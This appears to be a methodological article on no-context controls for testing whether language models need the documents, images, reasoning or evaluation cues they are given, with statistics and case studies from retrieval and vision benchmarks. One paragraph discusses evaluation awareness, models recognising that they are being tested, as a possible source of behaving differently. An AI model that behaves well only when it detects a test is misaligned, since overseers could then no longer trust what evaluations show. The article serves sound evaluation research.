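# Controls that test whether a language model needed the context it was given

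## What a no-context control is

A no-context control repeats an experiment on a language model without the thing that the experimenter supplied and wants to credit with the result. A small example from 2018 shows why such a control is useful. bAbI is a set of twenty artificial reading tasks, each made up of short passages with questions about them. In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) trained a neural network on task 18, and it answered 93% of the questions correctly. They also trained the same kind of network on a copy of the task whose passages had been scrambled so that they carried no information about the answers. That network answered 91% correctly.

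A network with no passages to read scored 91%, almost as high as the 93% scored by the network that had them, so we should expect a high score on this task whether or not a network reads anything. The original network may still have used its passages, but its score gives no reason to think it did, even though the task has the form of a reading test.

Without a passage, the network could rely only on patterns in the questions themselves. Present-day language models can also draw on the many facts they learned in training. *NanoKnow* (Gu, Jedidi and Lin, 2026) gives the example of a question about when anyone was last on the moon. A large model given a passage containing the date will answer December 1972. It will very probably give the same answer without the passage, because the date appeared many times in its training text. Gu and colleagues could check directly whether an answer was in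 the training text, because they worked with nanochat, a family of small models whose entire training text is public. They sorted real search queries by whether the answer occurs in that text. Without a passage, a model of 1.9 billion parameters answered 19.6% of the queries whose answers were in its training text, and 0.8% of the queries whose answers were not.

### The terms

The context is whatever researchers supply to the model and credit with the effect they observe. It can be a document, a search tool, space to reason in writing, a sign that the model is being tested, or a set of internal activations (the numbers a model computes as it processes text). Engineers often use "context" to mean everything in a model's prompt, but here it excludes the question, which stays in the prompt in a no-context control.

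Parametric knowledge is what a model can produce from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, without being shown the material. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2023) contrasts it with non-parametric knowledge, the chunks of text that a retrieval system fetches. A model works closed-book when it answers a question without documents or tools. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer, 2020) named this task closed-book question answering and compared the model to a student who must memorize everything before the exam.

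A no-context control runs the same experiment without the context under study and keeps everything else the same, including the model, the questions and the scoring. For retrieval and search, the control is a closed-book run. *From Crawled to Published* (2025) describes a system that answers questions from retrieved web material. Its control removes that material and asks the same model for its best guess. The model still scored 0.67 out of 1 on questions derived from Wikipedia, but close to zero on questions about financial figures. A good score with retrieval is therefore strong evidence that retrieval helped on the financial questions, but only weak evidence that it helped on the Wikipedia ones. Nobody could have known this from the scores with retrieval alone.

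### Four things to take away

A no-context control tests whether a model would have given the same answer without the documents it was given. For an agent, meaning a model that acts in steps and can run searches along the way, it tests whether the agent would have done so without its tools. An agent may already have an answer before it searches and use the web to confirm it, which looks a lot like research to an observer.

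In these two cases "answering from parametric knowledge" is literally what the control detects. The context brings information in from outside, the weights are the rival source, and taking away the context leaves only the weights. (A calculator is a slightly odd member of the group. It supplies work and no facts, so removing it tests whether the model can do the sum itself.)

A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before its answer, and the control tests whether the model would have given the same answer without writing it. This matters because people read chains of thought to find out why a model did something, and if the answer never depended on the text, they may not find the reason there. Unlike context supplied to the model, a chain of thought comes from the same weights as the answer, so we cannot cleanly separate what the model already knew from what it learned from the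 context.

*Thinking to Recall* (2026) gives closed-book factual questions to hybrid models, in which an instruction turns written reasoning on or off. The weights are identical in both conditions and no new facts are supplied, so a difference in scores means the reasoning changed how much of its stored knowledge the model could recall. A drop after removing the reasoning therefore shows that the reasoning mattered, but it does not show that the model lacked the knowledge, as a drop after removing a document would.

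Evaluation cues are the kind of context that fits this control least well. They are signs in a prompt from which a model might tell that it is being tested rather than talking to an ordinary user, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. Removing a cue tests whether the model would still treat the situation as a test, and whether it would still behave the same way. In both cases, the model draws on a way of behaving or a familiarity with how tests tend to look, which it learned in training, rather than on a stored fact. The control's logic still applies. If good conduct persists after the cue is removed, that cue does not explain it, though another cue the experimenter overlooked might.

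### Where the control came from

The practice developed in work on datasets, some years before anyone applied it to chatbots. An early and influential example comes from visual question answering, in which a system answers a question about a photograph. In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) trained a model that received only the question. It scored 48.21, against 60.36 for the best system with access to the images. The model could often answer without the image because people had looked at the picture while writing each question, so they asked about a clock tower only when there was one. Answering "yes" to every question that began "Do you see a" was correct 87% of the time.

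Goyal and colleagues then had workers find, for most of the questions, a similar photograph with a different answer. Without retraining, the best system's score fell from 60.36 to 54.22 on the new pairs. This drop matters more than the question-only score because it shows that the full system had been relying on the wording of the questions even when it was given the pictures.

The same thing happened shortly afterwards in natural language inference, where a system gets a premise and a hypothesis and must decide whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, conflicts with it, or does neither. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) gave a simple classifier only the hypotheses. It got 67% right on the largest of these datasets, where always choosing the most common label gets 34.3%. The classifier could do this because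 paid workers had written the hypotheses, and a worker who needs a contradiction in a hurry tends to put in a "no" or a "nobody".

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, tried ten such datasets and beat the most-common-label guess on six. They noted that a model that does without the premise may be using knowledge of the world, which they thought might be defensible as part of understanding language, or statistical accidents of the dataset, which is harder to defend. With large models, the balance seems to have shifted towards knowledge. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) repeats the hypothesis-only experiment in another form by having current models judge factual claims with no evidence. Every model beat chance, which the paper attributes to parametric knowledge. The distinction makes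 little difference to an experimenter who wants to credit the evidence, because knowledge and statistical accidents both produce right answers that the evidence did not cause.

Some tests were hard to answer without the passage. On SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, Kaushik and Lipton's network matched the reference answer exactly 70.7% of the time with the paragraph and 0.6% without it. Another dataset, built from CNN news stories, replaced names with anonymous markers so that a system could not use what it had learned about particular people. Accuracy on that dataset fell from 77.8% to 25.6% without the passage.

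All of these are partial-input baselines. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes a procedure in which the researcher removes part of the input from both the training and test sets, then trains a new model from scratch on what is left. The result is about the dataset, specifically whether any model can solve it from partial input. The present-day control for a language model usually removes the context only from the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged, so the result is about that model.

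Two arguments from this period limit what either version can prove. Feng and colleagues argued that when a score collapses without the context, the model needed something in the context, but not necessarily what the experimenter had in mind. They built a dataset that hid each label in a pair of code words, one in the premise and one in the hypothesis. A system that sees only one of the words scores at chance, but a system that sees both can score perfectly without understanding the text. Real data had a milder form of the problem. Giving a hypothesis-only model just the last noun of the premise raised its score from 70.1% to 74.6%.

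A high score without the context does not show that a model ignores the context when it has it. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) took 600 examples that a model could mostly get right without the context and edited the context so that the correct label changed. A model given the full input mostly did not ignore the context. It followed the edit in 75% to 90% of cases for seven of the eight kinds of change, and in 42% for the eighth, where a neutral pair had become an entailment.

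If a model scores high in a no-context control, we can't conclude from its correct answers that it used the context it was given. It may still have used the context, but finding out takes another kind of experiment, such as Srikanth and Rudinger's, which alters the context rather than just removing it.

Roberts and colleagues fine-tuned T5, a family of Google language models, to answer trivia and search questions from the question alone. Such scores had been used to check for bad datasets, but they used theirs to measure how much knowledge a model has stored, a capability that people were trying to increase.

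### Why the problem grows

Larger models answered more questions correctly without context. Roberts and colleagues tested T5 models closed-book, meaning without any supporting text, on a collection of quiz questions called TriviaQA. The smallest model, with 220 million parameters, scored 23.8, and the largest, with 11 billion, scored 42.3. Mallen and colleagues found that size helped mainly with popular facts. On their 4,000 least popular questions, a model with 6 billion parameters got 16%, and a version of GPT-3, a far larger model, got 19%. For a while, then, asking about obscure facts seemed to be a way to keep models from answering without the context.

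*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tested 13 models and distinguished the facts a model has stored from the facts it can recall on request. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts in the benchmark but often failed to recall them, especially the obscure ones. Some of these failures went away when the model could reason first. This is a problem for anyone who relies on a closed-book score from a model that answers immediately, because the missing answers may already be in the weights, and longer reasoning or a somewhat better successor may recover them.

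SQuAD questions once looked hard to answer without the paragraph. The 2018 network could match only 0.6% of the answers that way, while nanochat models of about 2 billion parameters, very small by current standards, match 11% to 17%. The comparison is rough, since the 2018 network had to pick its answer out of scrambled text and the nanochat figure covers only questions whose answers occur in the training data. Context also helps a model relatively less when the model knows more. On the search queries, a passage containing the answer multiplied the score of a 1.9-billion-parameter nanochat by about 2.4, and that of a 2.2-billion-parameter one by about 2.0.

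The age of the facts has a similar effect. *LiveSearchBench* (2025) automatically generates questions from changes to Wikidata, a public database of facts, with one set from late 2021 and another from mid-2025. A 3-billion-parameter model without retrieval scored 17.0% on the older facts and 3.3% on the newer ones. Memory doesn't explain all of that gap, because the same model with retrieval also fell, from 26.7% to 13.2%. The newer questions may be harder, or their answers harder to find. The 2025 facts will also age, and later models will have been trained on text about them.

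Whether a test requires its documents therefore depends on the model as well as the test. In *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap*, da Silva and Eicher (2026) label an article as potentially memorizable for a given model if it appeared before that model's training cutoff, and as new if it appeared after, so one article can have different labels for different models in the same study. Anyone who runs a benchmark on a newer model has to run the control again, because the closed-book score in the benchmark's original paper goes out of date. This is true even if the questions are kept secret, because a model with broad enough knowledge can answer questions it has never seen, as *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) points out about search benchmarks.

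## Designing the control and measuring what the context adds

Rerunning the control for each new model usually takes little effort. Deciding how to run it takes more thought, because there are several ways to remove the context and a model may respond differently to each. In one experiment, rewording the prompt raised the closed-book score from 0 to 0.67 on the same questions.

Many of the examples here come from vision-language models, which take pictures as well as text. Researchers in that field have compared possible controls in unusual detail, and a picture serves as the context in their experiments, just as a document does in a test of retrieval.

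### What to remove

*Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) uses the simplest form of the control, removing the image from questions about images and leaving the questions unchanged. Open models correctly answered 40–69% of the basic questions with the image and 5–9% without it. Accuracy had already fallen when the researchers rewrote the questions to borrow less from existing text, but the new questions may just have been harder. Harder questions can't explain the drop from removing the image, because the questions stayed the same.

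The parts of the prompt that remain can still reveal the answer. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), a Polish vision-language benchmark, therefore uses both the usual control, which removes the picture, and a second one that removes the question but keeps the picture. In multiple-choice items, the second control also keeps the answer options, so a model that still picks the right one has done so without seeing the question.

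Naming the test in the prompt can help a model answer without the context. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) studies how models answer questions about images they never received. Adding a sentence that named the dataset raised Gemini-3-Pro's image-free accuracy on two datasets, probably because the model had learned their patterns in training. The study's standard prompts contain such a sentence, so its image-free scores include any effect of the name. If the original experiment named the dataset, the control should name it too, but a second run without the name would help measure its effect.

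A control can also remove too much. *From Crawled to Published* has 50 questions, most of which ask which of several companies had the highest value of some financial measure. In its closed-book control, the model got 6% of them right without any retrieved text, which suggests that the answers came from the retrieved figures. But the paper also reports 17 correct answers to questions for which the system had retrieved only part of the evidence. In 12 of these, the retrieved text included the winning company's name, but mostly not the figure that made it the winner. In the other five, the text didn't include the name either. The questions list the candidates, typically about three, so a model can often guess the right one.

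Removing only the sentences that contain the deciding figures tests whether the model worked the answer out from the evidence, which is usually the more interesting claim. Removing all the retrieved text can't show this, because it tests only whether retrieval helped at all.

### Deleting, blanking or replacing it

Deleting the context is the simplest option, but it changes the form of the input as well as its content. *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026) found that LLaVA, a vision-language model built on the text model Vicuna, did consistently worse than Vicuna on ordinary text exams when it was given no picture. A low score after deletion may therefore come partly from the unusual input, which would make the context look more valuable than it was.

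One control replaces the context with a blank that has the same form. *HumanVQA* (2026) asked each of its models 960 picture questions a second time, without the pictures. Models that can run on text alone got no image, and models that require an image got a uniform gray one. Accuracy was 57–94% with the pictures and 49–60% without them. The equivalent for a document would be an empty passage under the usual heading. However, a model can detect that the context is blank and decline to answer.

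The experimenter can also replace the context with something irrelevant, which is one kind of substitution control. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, paired each question separately with its own image, a black image, a different real image from the same domain and a real image from another domain. Given one of the three unsuitable images, off-the-shelf models answered as though they had the right one 45–88% of the time. After the researchers trained the models to decline in such cases, errors on black images disappeared, and most remaining errors were on wrong images from the same domain, such as somebody else's chest X-ray.

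An irrelevant context of the same kind as the original is the hardest of these controls for a model to detect. It is also the hardest for the experimenter to get right, because the replacement may happen to contain what the question asks about. When two people labeled a sample of the responses, they disagreed on 46 of 140 when the model was given a wrong image from the same domain, and on 13 of 140 when it was given a blank one. Irrelevant text may also distract a model, so a score below the closed-book score does not mean that the model knew less. Running the test both with irrelevant text and with no context separates the effect of distraction from the effect of losing the original context.

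Contradictory material, such as Srikanth and Rudinger's edited examples described earlier, tests instead whether the model uses the text it is given. If the model changes its answer to match the altered text, it must have read the text. If it keeps the old answer, something other than the text determined that answer, most likely memory. Neither result shows how many questions the model could have answered without any context. Following a false document also doesn't prove that the model would have relied on a true one, because when memory and the document agree, either is enough to produce the answer.

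### Whether to tell the model that something is missing

Asadi and colleagues tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-3-Pro on three medical and three general benchmarks. They ran each benchmark once with its images or video frames and once with the same prompts but no images, without telling the models that anything was missing. They call the second condition mirage-mode because models in it tend to describe pictures that do not exist. On a separate set of 200 questions without images, models described nonexistent pictures more than 60% of the time on average. Gemini-3-Pro, for example, reported exactly 98 people when asked to estimate the size of a crowd. Adding a routine instruction to base statements on the visual evidence raised the rate to 90–100% for most models.

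In mirage-mode, the four models kept an average of 70–80% of the accuracy they had with images. The figure ranged from 60% to 99% depending on the benchmark, with the medical benchmarks at the upper end. These ratios don't correct for guessing. One of the medical benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of 430 yes-or-no questions, so random guessing would score about 50%, which is at least half of any model's accuracy.

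The paper also reports that in every pairing of model and benchmark, accuracy without images was larger than the amount images added. That is close to guaranteed on yes-or-no questions, where guessing scores about 50% and leaves only about 50 points to gain. The paper's question counts also seem to contain two exceptions, both for Gemini-3-Pro. It correctly answered 335 of 1,042 microscopy questions (32%) without images and 68.8% with them, a gain of about 37 points. On the medical benchmark MedXpertQA-MM, its accuracy rose from 38% to 78%, a gain of about 40 points. Still, four of the strongest models of their time correctly answered a large share of visual questions without the images.

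The researchers then told GPT-5.1, on three of the benchmarks, that the image had been removed and asked for a best guess with a reason. Accuracy fell on all three. On MMMU-Pro, a collection of university-level questions in 30 subjects, accuracy was higher with silent removal in 23 subjects, lower in 5 and the same in 2.

Asadi and colleagues infer that a model behaving as if it had an image draws on patterns it does not use when asked to guess without one. This may be right, but they compared the two using one model and one wording, and the added instruction also asked for a written reason, so it is hard to say which part of the instruction lowered performance. Either way, people who build benchmarks often look for questions that don't need the image by asking a model to guess without it, and they will miss some of those questions.

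The prompt's wording mattered in the opposite direction in the closed-book test in *From Crawled to Published*, which gave GPT-5 mini two prompts. One was the system's usual prompt with the space for retrieved text left empty. It told the model to rely only on the supplied context, not its internal knowledge, and to say so if the context was insufficient. The other asked the model to answer from its own knowledge.

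| Questions | Outside knowledge forbidden | Best guess | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single figures from company filings | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| Comparisons between companies | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.63 |
| Wikipedia questions | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Web puzzles with many clues | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.79 |

The first prompt repeats the original experiment with only the context removed. Taken at face value, its result credits retrieval with all 86 points on the Wikipedia questions, although the model could answer two-thirds of them from memory. In the real system, the model did not reliably follow the prompt's ban on outside knowledge. Of 34 Wikipedia questions that it answered correctly from incomplete evidence, eight had answers that appeared nowhere in the retrieved text. The model seems to have obeyed the ban when the context was empty and sometimes broken it when the context was insufficient,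 so a score of zero from such a prompt measures obedience more than knowledge.

*From Crawled to Published* calls the two figures a leak floor and a parametric ceiling. "Ceiling" slightly overstates the second figure, because the best-guess prompt still let the model say it didn't know. Random guessing in a three-way comparison would be right a third of the time, so the model's 6% suggests that it mostly declined to answer. It would probably have scored higher if the prompt had required an answer.

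A sensible design therefore includes at least two runs without the context, one that silently removes it and one that also demands an answer. The silent run best approximates how the model would have done in the actual experiment without the context, unless the original prompt forbids outside knowledge. A paper claiming that the model could not have known the answers should report the higher of the two scores, because a wrong answer may only reflect a bad prompt, whereas a right answer shows, luck aside, that the model could manage without the context.

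### How many attempts, and whether reasoning stays on

Models give different answers on different runs, so a single attempt at each question is a noisy measure of what a model can do. *MMGist* (2026) collects eight answers per question without the image and averages their accuracy. The average is 66.7% on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, the predecessor of MMMU-Pro.

Another option is pass@k, which counts a question as answered if at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is

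1 − (1 − p)^k

Sampling several answers and checking whether any is correct is a good way to find out whether the answer to an open-ended question is in the weights at all, since a model is unlikely to guess an obscure date by luck. The method is nearly useless for multiple-choice questions, because eight random guesses at a four-option question include the right answer 90% of the time.

*DRBENCHER* (2026), a test of research agents, takes the majority verdict of three runs for each question. This gives one right-or-wrong result per question, which some statistical tests require, but it tends to hide an answer that the model finds one time in three. A majority verdict therefore suits claims about what a model usually does better than claims about what it can ever do. For either kind of claim, the model needs the same number of attempts with the context as without it.

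The control and the run with context also need the same reasoning setting. Reasoning can aid recall, so switching it off only in the control would lower the closed-book score and overstate what the context adds. Asadi and colleagues left reasoning on throughout, but they gave GPT-5 "high" effort with images and "medium" without, because at high effort it sometimes never finished. They checked several datasets and found no significant difference between the two settings. Without that check, a reader could not have told how much of the gap in scores came from the images.

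### From two scores to a contribution

The context contribution is the score with the context minus the score without it, on the same items. It can differ widely between models that score about the same with the context. In HumanVQA, GPT-6-Luna scored 88.4% with the images and 54.3% without them, while GPT-4.1 scored 87.0% and 59.6%. The images therefore added 34 points for GPT-6-Luna and 27 for GPT-4.1.

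A single average can hide large differences between domains. The gain from the image ranged from 1 to 77 points across the ten domains that Ahmed and colleagues tested, which included chest X-rays and scanned documents.

Suppose a model answers 200 four-option questions, once with a passage and once without.

| | Right without the passage | Wrong without the passage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right with the passage | 130 | 38 | 168 |
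| Wrong with the passage | 10 | 22 | 32 |
| Total | 140 | 60 | 200 |

The model scores 84% with the passage and 70% without it, so the passage contributes 14 points.

Some of the 140 right answers without the passage were luck. If the model knows a share k of the answers and picks evenly among m options for the rest, its score s will be k + (1 − k)/m. Solving for k gives the usual correction for guessing:

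k = (s − 1/m) / (1 − 1/m)

With s = 0.70 and m = 4, k is 0.60. The model knew about 120 answers without the passage and guessed another 20 correctly. This assumes that the model either knows an answer or guesses at random. A model that can rule out two of the four options will guess correctly more often, so the formula will overestimate how many answers it knows.

The passage added only 14 points, but most of the questions left no room for improvement because the model had already answered them correctly without it. Of the 60 questions it missed without the passage, it answered 38 (63%) correctly with it. The same formula, applied to these 60 questions, suggests that the passage supplied about 31 of the correct answers and that the model guessed the other seven.

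Guessing could explain the ten questions that the model answered correctly only without the passage, so the passage need not have misled it. If 20 of its correct answers without the passage were lucky guesses, and it guessed again on those questions, it would get about 15 of them wrong.

Is the contribution itself more than chance? McNemar's test answers this using only the questions on which the two runs disagree. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) gives the version with a continuity correction:

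χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

Here b is the number of questions that the model gets right only with the context, and c is the number it gets right only without it. When b is 38 and c is 10, the result is 27²/48, or 15.2. A value that large would occur about once in 10,000 times if the passage made no difference. The other 152 questions don't count because the model got them right both times or wrong both times. When the results differ on only a few questions, the exact version of the test in *MameLoshnLM* (2026) is safer. It treats each differing result as a fair coin toss and calculates the probability that 48 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 38 to 10, which is about 6 in 100,000.

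A tiny probability of this kind doesn't mean that the contribution is large. For its size, we need the standard error of the paired difference:

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

With n = 200, the standard error is 3.3 points, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 7.5 to 20.5 points. Treating the two runs as if they had used different questions would raise the standard error to 4.1 points and lose some of the precision gained by using the same questions in both.

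If several questions share a passage, the model tends to get them right or wrong together, so the interval is too narrow. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) describes a random-effects model that handles such clusters and more than two sets of scores at once. It was designed for comparing language models, but it would also suit an experiment that runs deleted, blank and contradicting versions of the context on the same questions.

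Evaluators can also use results for individual questions to remove the ones that did not need the context. Asadi and colleagues do this with a procedure called B-Clean, which runs every candidate model without images, removes each question that at least one of them answered correctly, and then scores all the models, with images, on the rest. With GPT-5.1, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-3-Pro as candidates, this left 240 of 1,042 questions in the microscopy benchmark MicroVQA, 514 of 2,000 in MedXpertQA-MM and 428 of 1,730 in MMMU-Pro. The ranking of the models changed on two of the three benchmarks.

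For MMMU-Pro, 75% of the questions were removed, but this does not show that three-quarters of them could be answered without looking. If the questions had four options, as the paper describes, three models guessing independently would remove 58% of them by luck alone.

The scores on the remaining questions are also hard to interpret. GPT-5.1's score on MicroVQA fell from 61.5% to 15.4% after filtering, although random guessing should score at least 20% because the questions have at most five options. This can happen because the filter removes every question that the model answered correctly blind. A model that ignored the pictures and repeated its blind answers would score zero on the rest. Asadi and colleagues say that the filtered scores can only be used to compare the models used in the filtering. *HumanVQA* filters separately for each model, leaving between 317 and 498 of its 960 questions,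 so each model is tested on a somewhat different set.

### Measuring the contribution in bits

When answers are scored only as right or wrong, a passage that raises the probability of the right answer from 30% to 45% may leave the score unchanged, even though it helped. A finer measure uses the probabilities themselves.

Ordinary information theory is not quite suitable because it assumes unlimited computing power. By its measure, an encrypted message carries as much information about its subject as the plain text, since somebody with enough time could decrypt it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, therefore count only the information that a given family of models, V, can extract. Their measure starts from the surprisal of the right answer, which is −log₂ of the probability a model gave it. The family's entropy, H, is the lowest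 average surprisal that any model in the family can reach.

Let Y be the right answer, Q the question and C the context. The usable information that the context adds to the question is

H(Y | Q) − H(Y | Q, C)

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) introduced this conditional form in *Conditional probing* to measure what a network's internal activations reveal beyond the identity of the word being processed. They trained one probe on the baseline plus the activations and another on the baseline plus a row of zeros. The second probe is a no-context control, with the zeros as the blank. *Data Checklist* (2024) uses the same quantity to test datasets for unwanted shortcuts. In theory this quantity can't be negative, because Xu and colleagues require the family to include models that ignore the extra input.

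For single questions, Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, introduced a pointwise version. With the question kept in both terms, it becomes

log₂ p(y | q, c) − log₂ p(y | q)

A passage that raises the probability of the right answer from 0.25 to 0.80 adds about 1.7 bits. One that raises it from 0.90 to 0.95 adds less than 0.1 bits, and one that halves it scores −1 bit. Single questions can have negative scores even though the theoretical average can't be negative. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that some of the lowest-scoring examples in their datasets were mislabeled.

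The theory requires two fitted models, one trained with the context and one trained without it, because H(Y | Q) represents the best that any model in the family can do from the question alone. Most people who run a no-context control instead prompt a single frozen model twice, once with the context and once without. That model was not trained to do its best without the context, so its no-context probabilities only approximate the best achievable from the question alone.

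*Mirage* gives some idea of how large the difference can be. The researchers took Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model that cannot process images, and fine-tuned it on 100,000 questions from the chest X-ray benchmark ReXVQA, with the X-rays removed. On held-out questions, it beat every frontier vision-language model in the comparison and exceeded the radiologists' average by more than 10%. The questions evidently contain many clues to the answers that a model can find only by training on them, so a frozen model's image-free score would have missed much of this. As with the older partial-input baselines, the result is evidence about the benchmark, not about the frontier models.

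Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Pointwise V-Usable Information In-Context-ly*, tested the shortcut by replacing the two fine-tuned models with two prompts to one frozen model, one containing worked examples and the other only their labels. Averages barely changed when they swapped in different examples, and they call the estimates stable. Values for individual items varied more, with an average correlation of 0.55 across different sets of examples and 23% of correlations below 0.3. An average over a few hundred questions is therefore probably reliable, but a ranking of individual questions by how much each needed its context may not be.

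The approximation is acceptable when an experimenter only wants to know whether this particular model needed the document, since the frozen model is the subject of the experiment. It is best to report the result as a difference in log-probability and reserve the term "usable information" for cases with two fitted models.

The same quantity may explain why models learn to ignore their context. Ahmed and colleagues prove that, in the ideal case, the best predictor that ignores the image has a higher training loss than the best predictor overall by exactly H(Y | Q) − H(Y | Q, C), where C is the image. When the answers are easy to predict from the questions alone, using the image barely lowers the training loss.

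In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) measure how much the question contributes by itself. Their Prior Harnessing Index compares the log-probability of the right answer given the question with its log-probability given only "What is the answer?" For the small model Ovis2.5-2B, the index averaged 1.20 on MMMU-Pro and 0.30 on MedXpertQA, so the question text helped. On VQA-RAD it averaged −0.41, so the question text made the model assign the right answer a lower probability.

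Yet the models often gave the same answer with and without the image on VQA-RAD, too. Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that a model sometimes answers from the text alone and sometimes forms something like an internal picture of the missing image.

To look for evidence, they trained probes on activations recorded while the image was present. They labeled a response "mirage-like" if it closely matched the model's response without the image, and "non-mirage" if the model had responded without the image that it couldn't see one. They also paired paraphrases of the same question that had received opposite labels, so that a probe could not succeed by detecting the topic. Simple probes on the networks' main stream of activations got 57–75% right, while a classifier that saw only the words of the response got 45–67%.

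Another probe, which used the difference between the activations with and without the image, reached 97% in one setting. That figure is less impressive than it seems, because the label depends on what the model wrote without the image, and one of the two sets of activations the probe uses comes from that same run. The lower figures still suggest that a model's activations distinguish the answers it would have given without the image. Ben-Levi and colleagues offer the two mechanisms as a hypothesis, and testing it would require altering the activations and checking whether the answers change.

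## Testing whether a model uses the documents it is given

Developers of systems that answer from documents usually claim that the answers are grounded, meaning that they came from the supplied text. A grounded answer depends on what the passage said, so the model would have answered differently if the passage had said something else. Measuring accuracy can't establish this, because the model could have remembered a right answer instead of reading it in the passage. Checking that the search step found the right passage doesn't help much either, since the model may not have needed it.

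Tests differ widely in how much a model needs the documents. *REPLIQA* (Monteiro, Noël and colleagues, 2024) gave six models questions from the TriviaQA quiz collection, with and without the accompanying Wikipedia articles. Removing the article made no significant difference, and the GPT models did slightly better without it. The documents helped more in *AfriEconQA* (Ajayi, Alaba and colleagues, 2026), which asked about details in World Bank reports from 2024 and 2025. Four recent models, including GPT-5.5, scored between 0.22 and 0.36 on a measure of word overlap with the reference answer when they saw only the question. The best score with retrieved passages was 0.594. About a fifth of the questions are multiple-choice, so guessing accounts for some of the question-only scores.

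### Splitting the questions into known and unknown

Adding a passage can only raise the score on questions a model gets wrong closed-book (without documents) and only lower it on those it gets right. It is therefore better to run the model closed-book first, label each question as known or unknown for that model, and report the scores with documents separately for each group. Correct answers to unknown questions are this method's best evidence that the model used the documents.

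Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, applied this split to four models with 360 million to 7 billion parameters. The study compared no retrieval, a dense retriever (which searches by similarity of meaning) and an "oracle" condition, which always supplied a passage containing the answer. A pilot with 200 questions also included BM25, a standard keyword search, which lowered the score of every model tested with it. The main results cover 756 questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the three larger models.

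| Questions | Passages from | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | Dense retriever | 4.6 | 6.2 | 8.0 |
| Unknown | Oracle | 10.0 | 12.8 | 14.6 |
| Known | Dense retriever | 36.0 | 46.4 | 48.8 |
| Known | Oracle | 43.0 | 54.4 | 58.4 |

By the study's definitions, a model without retrieval would score 0% on the unknown questions and 100% on the known ones. With retrieval, the smallest model answered no questions correctly in either group.

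Pandey concludes that models of this size fail on 85–100% of the questions they don't know, even when the passage contains the answer, and that retrieval makes them miss 42–100% of the questions they had answered correctly without it. The 100% in both ranges comes from the smallest model, which knew the answers to only 11 questions. Excluding that model, the second range is 42–64%.

The scoring also counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference exactly, apart from details such as capital letters and punctuation. One model wrote that the Eiffel Tower was built between 1887 and 1889 for the 1889 World's Fair, and this counted as wrong because the reference answer was "1889". Accepting wordy and partial matches raises the 7B model's oracle score on unknown questions from 14.6% to about 21%. The strict rule probably also exaggerates the damage to accuracy on known questions. A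 question counted as known only if the model gave a bare, exactly matching answer closed-book, and a passage in the prompt may lead it to write a full sentence instead.

The oracle passages may be a bigger problem. Pandey searched a sample of about 2% of English Wikipedia for passages containing the reference answer, and found one for 756 of 1,000 questions. It would be surprising if 2% of Wikipedia answered three-quarters of the questions. For example, one question asks which country the Jutland Peninsula is in, and any passage that mentions Denmark contains the reference answer. Dropping the lowest-scoring 15% of the passages barely changed the results, but coincidental matches may make up much more than 15%. The 7B model's failures included many refusals (24%), and some of these may have been correct responses to a passage that didn't answer the question.

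Some of the loss on known questions may also come from lucky guesses in the closed-book run. Repeating that run with slightly different wording would show how much loss to expect without any passage.

In *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025) found that all 11 models they tested, from 1 billion parameters up to GPT-4o, did at least as well with retrieval as without it in more than 80% of cases. They retrieved passages from the whole of Wikipedia and used another model to judge the answers. Their figure seems to contradict the results above, but it includes questions that a model got wrong both times. Pandey's 7B model knew 18.5% of the questions and got 51.2% of those wrong with the dense retriever, which is 9.5% of the total, so it would score about 90% by the same measure.

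The same results can therefore support both "retrieval destroys half of what the model knew" and "retrieval does no harm nine times out of ten". Reports of the split should give each group's size as well as its score. The studies still disagree about the overall effect. Cao and colleagues found that retrieval usually helped, whereas the 7B model's total score fell by about 3 points with the dense retriever. That retriever found a passage containing the answer for only 16% of questions, so there was little to gain.

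If a model's training text is public, researchers can also label questions by whether the answers appear in it, as Gu and colleagues did for nanochat. For each question, they searched 97 million web documents by keyword and kept any of the top 100 results that contained the answer. Another model then checked whether the surrounding text answered the question. This check lowered the share of search queries with an answer in the training text from 73.9% to 66.2%.

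A model doesn't know everything in its training text. Even the best nanochat model could recall only 28% of the search-query answers that Gu and colleagues had found there. Recall also depended on repetition. In the larger models, it was more than twice as high for answers found in more than 50 documents as for those found in one to five. Labels based on whether an answer appears in the training text are therefore much better for identifying answers a model can't have known than answers it does know.

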